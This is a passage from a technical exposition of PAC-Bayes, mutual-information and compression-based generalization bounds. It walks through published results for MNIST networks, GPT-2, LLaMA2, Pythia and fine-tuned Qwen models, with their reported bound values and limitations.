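We have to fix λ in advance, but trying a grid of values loosens the bound only slightly. With the best λ, the added terms equal √((KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ))/(2n)). Applying Markov's inequality to an exponential gives the log(1/δ) term directly, so we don't need to convert an expected bound into a high-probability one.

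In *Computing nonvacuous generalization bounds for deep (stochastic) neural networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) applied this approach to a network with 600 hidden units, which they trained on 55,000 MNIST images grouped into two classes of digits. They then added Gaussian noise to the weights and adjusted its size to minimise the bound. At δ = 0.035, the risk bound was 0.161, compared with a measured test error of 0.034.

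The relative entropy was 5,144 nats (one nat is 1/log 2 ≈ 1.44 bits), and the randomised network's training error was 0.028. With these values, the square-root formula would give an error bound of 0.244. The bound of 0.161 comes from a version that uses kl, as in the test-set bound. Lowering δ to 0.000001 would raise the 0.161 bound by only about 0.0002. A test set of 10,000 images would give a bound of about 0.039 for the same randomised network. The certificate doesn't cover the original network without noise.

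The choice of prior can determine whether the bound is useful. Suppose we use 100 examples to choose a 20-token prompt for a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Under a uniform prior, the chosen prompt has a negative log-probability of 216 nats, and the added term at δ = 0.05 is 1.05. A prior that gives the chosen prompt probability e^(−40) reduces the added term to 0.46. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) applies this idea with more informative priors.

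### Mutual information and the return of the tail problem

Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, bound the expected gap by the mutual information I between the sample and the learned predictor. We can derive their bound from the same change of measure. Let P be the average of Q over all samples, so that the mean of KL(Q‖P) is exactly I. If we average over samples instead of using Markov's inequality, the best λ gives

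E[R(f̂) − R_n(f̂)] ≤ √(I/(2n)).

We can't turn this into a high-probability bound by adding log(1/δ) to I, because a learner can concentrate its failures on a few samples, as the earlier learner B does. For example, take n = 10,000, with coin-flip labels and inputs drawn uniformly from 10¹⁰ possibilities. Suppose the learner memorises all the labels on one sample in a thousand, chosen according to the first input, and otherwise returns a constant. Then I is at most about 237 nats, and at δ = 0.0005 the proposed bound on the gap would be 0.11. But the gap is about 0.5 on the samples that the learner memorises, which have probability 0.001, so the bound fails more often than δ allows.

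One remedy is to apply Markov's inequality to KL(Q‖P), which replaces I with I/δ. Another is to require a stronger measure of information. Suppose that every event involving the sample and the predictor has probability at most e^k times what it would have if the predictor came from an independent sample. The smallest such k is the max-information. Hoeffding's inequality covers the independent case, so Pr(R(f̂) − R_n(f̂) ≥ t) ≤ e^k · exp(−2nt²), and with probability at least 1 − δ

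R(f̂) − R_n(f̂) ≤ √((k + log(1/δ))/(2n)).

If the learned weights themselves are ε-differentially private, replacing all n examples changes probabilities by a factor of at most e^(εn), so k ≤ εn. For ε = 0.01, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the gap is at most 0.072.

### Describing a language model in few bits

If Q puts all its mass on a single predictor f, its relative entropy to P is log(1/P(f)). We can then assign high prior probability to predictors with short descriptions. If f has a code of C bits, then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

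R(f) ≤ R_n(f) + √((C log 2 + 2 log C + log(1/δ))/(2n)).

This is a weighted union bound. The term 2 log C pays for stating where the code ends.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, applied it to GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million weights, treating each document as one example. Their loss is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct token, averaged over a document. Uniform guessing gives a loss of 15.62 bits per token. The loss has no upper limit, so they mix the model's predictions with a small share α of the uniform distribution, which keeps the loss at or below log₂(V/α) for a vocabulary of V tokens.

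For the ordinary model, the bound was 70.76 bits and the measured loss was 4.35 bits. A second version could be described by a short code because its weights could move only within a low-dimensional random subspace during training. Its bound was 12.12 bits, below the loss from random guessing, but its measured loss was 10.53 bits and it often produced ungrammatical text.

### Why tokens call for martingales

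A collection of text contains far more tokens than documents, but each token depends on the ones before it, so Hoeffding's inequality for independent examples does not apply. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) therefore use martingales. For a fixed model, let

Dᵢ = E[loss on token i | earlier tokens] − loss on token i.

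Dᵢ has mean zero given the earlier tokens. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality bounds the average of the Dᵢ, and a weighted union bound extends this to all models. In the compression bound, n is then the number of tokens.

With n = 9 billion tokens and δ = 0.05, GPT-2 small with coarsely rounded weights has a bound of 7.61 bits and still writes fluent text. For comparison, Lotfi and colleagues computed the same bound for models that predict each token from the previous few by counting, and the best of these had a bound of 10.5 bits.

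They also evaluated LLaMA2, a family of larger models, on 1.2 trillion tokens. With 2 bits per weight, the version with 7 billion weights has a bound of 4.28 bits, compared with 14.97 for random guessing. Its most likely next token is wrong at most 47.5% of the time. Describing the weights accounts for about 6 percentage points of this, which suggests a training error of roughly 40%. For 70 billion weights, the description costs about 20 points and the bound rises to 56.2%, even though the larger model fits the text better. (The paper's summary table instead lists 58.3%, which its full table gives for the chat version.)

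These bounds apply to the average loss on newly drawn next tokens in the contexts of the observed text, not in new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues report a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks as evidence that this quantity still matters. But the comparison includes only four sizes of GPT-2, and almost any measure that improves with size would correlate strongly. The restriction to known contexts is more natural in antibody design, where biologists modify existing sequences. An antibody model with 94 million weights has a bound of 1.62 bits, compared with 4.86 for guessing.

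*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) replaces Azuma–Hoeffding with a version of Freedman's inequality that estimates the variance from the data. This changes the bound's leading term from order √c to order c, where c is the model's description length in nats per training token. With 20 tokens per weight and 3 bits per weight, c is about 0.10. For a vocabulary of size V = 50,000 and a loss range of log V, the leading term falls from 2.5 to 1.1 nats.

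After adding the terms for smoothing, loss variation and rounding, Finzi and colleagues estimate a gap of 1.8 nats for a typical model. With a training loss of about 2 nats, the bound on the expected loss is about 3.8 nats, while random guessing gives a loss of about 11. They evaluated the bound at δ = 0.01 for the Pythia models, which were trained on a public text collection called the Pile. With billions of tokens, log(1/δ) adds almost nothing to c.

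They also estimate the information in the weights from how fast the loss falls during training. By this measure, the information grows only as the square root of the number of weights, so the bound would improve with scale. However, the calculation approximates the shortest description of the data given the model, so it does not give a strict guarantee.

### Fine-tuned models in 2026

Another way to shorten the description is to count learned features instead of weights. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) does this for Gemma-2B and obtains a bound of 13.60 bits. The measured value is 6.43 bits, and random guessing gives 17.97 bits.

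Bounds for fine-tuning can be much tighter, because the base model is fixed in advance and only the changes to its weights need to be described. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about 4 billion weights, on tasks with automatically checkable answers. They first trained a flexible teacher model by reinforcement learning. They then trained a student to imitate it by adjusting only 3,984 numbers, each rounded to one of five levels. Only the length of the student's description adds to the bound's complexity term, however much computation went into finding the student.

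The model chooses its answers at random, so they treat this randomness as a further independent input and sample 64 answers to each of 4,096 training prompts. The table evaluates their formula at δ = 0.05. Subtracting the last column from the measured accuracy gives the guaranteed accuracy.

| Task | Training prompts | Description in bits | Amount subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 0.109 |
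| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 0.077 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 0.083 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 0.060 |

For database queries, Zhu and colleagues report a guaranteed accuracy of 0.56 and a measured accuracy of 0.64, a slightly larger gap than the formula implies. The base model's accuracy was 0.04, so the guarantee shows that most of the improvement holds on new prompts from the same distribution.

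The students retain 84–97% of their teachers' performance, and the bound doesn't cover the teachers. It also requires a base model independent of the training prompts, which is hard to verify when the prompts come from public datasets.

Zhu and colleagues also prove a bound for prompts not used in training. It applies to both the teacher and the student, and with 4,096 such prompts and 64 answers to each, it subtracts only 0.024 at δ = 0.05.
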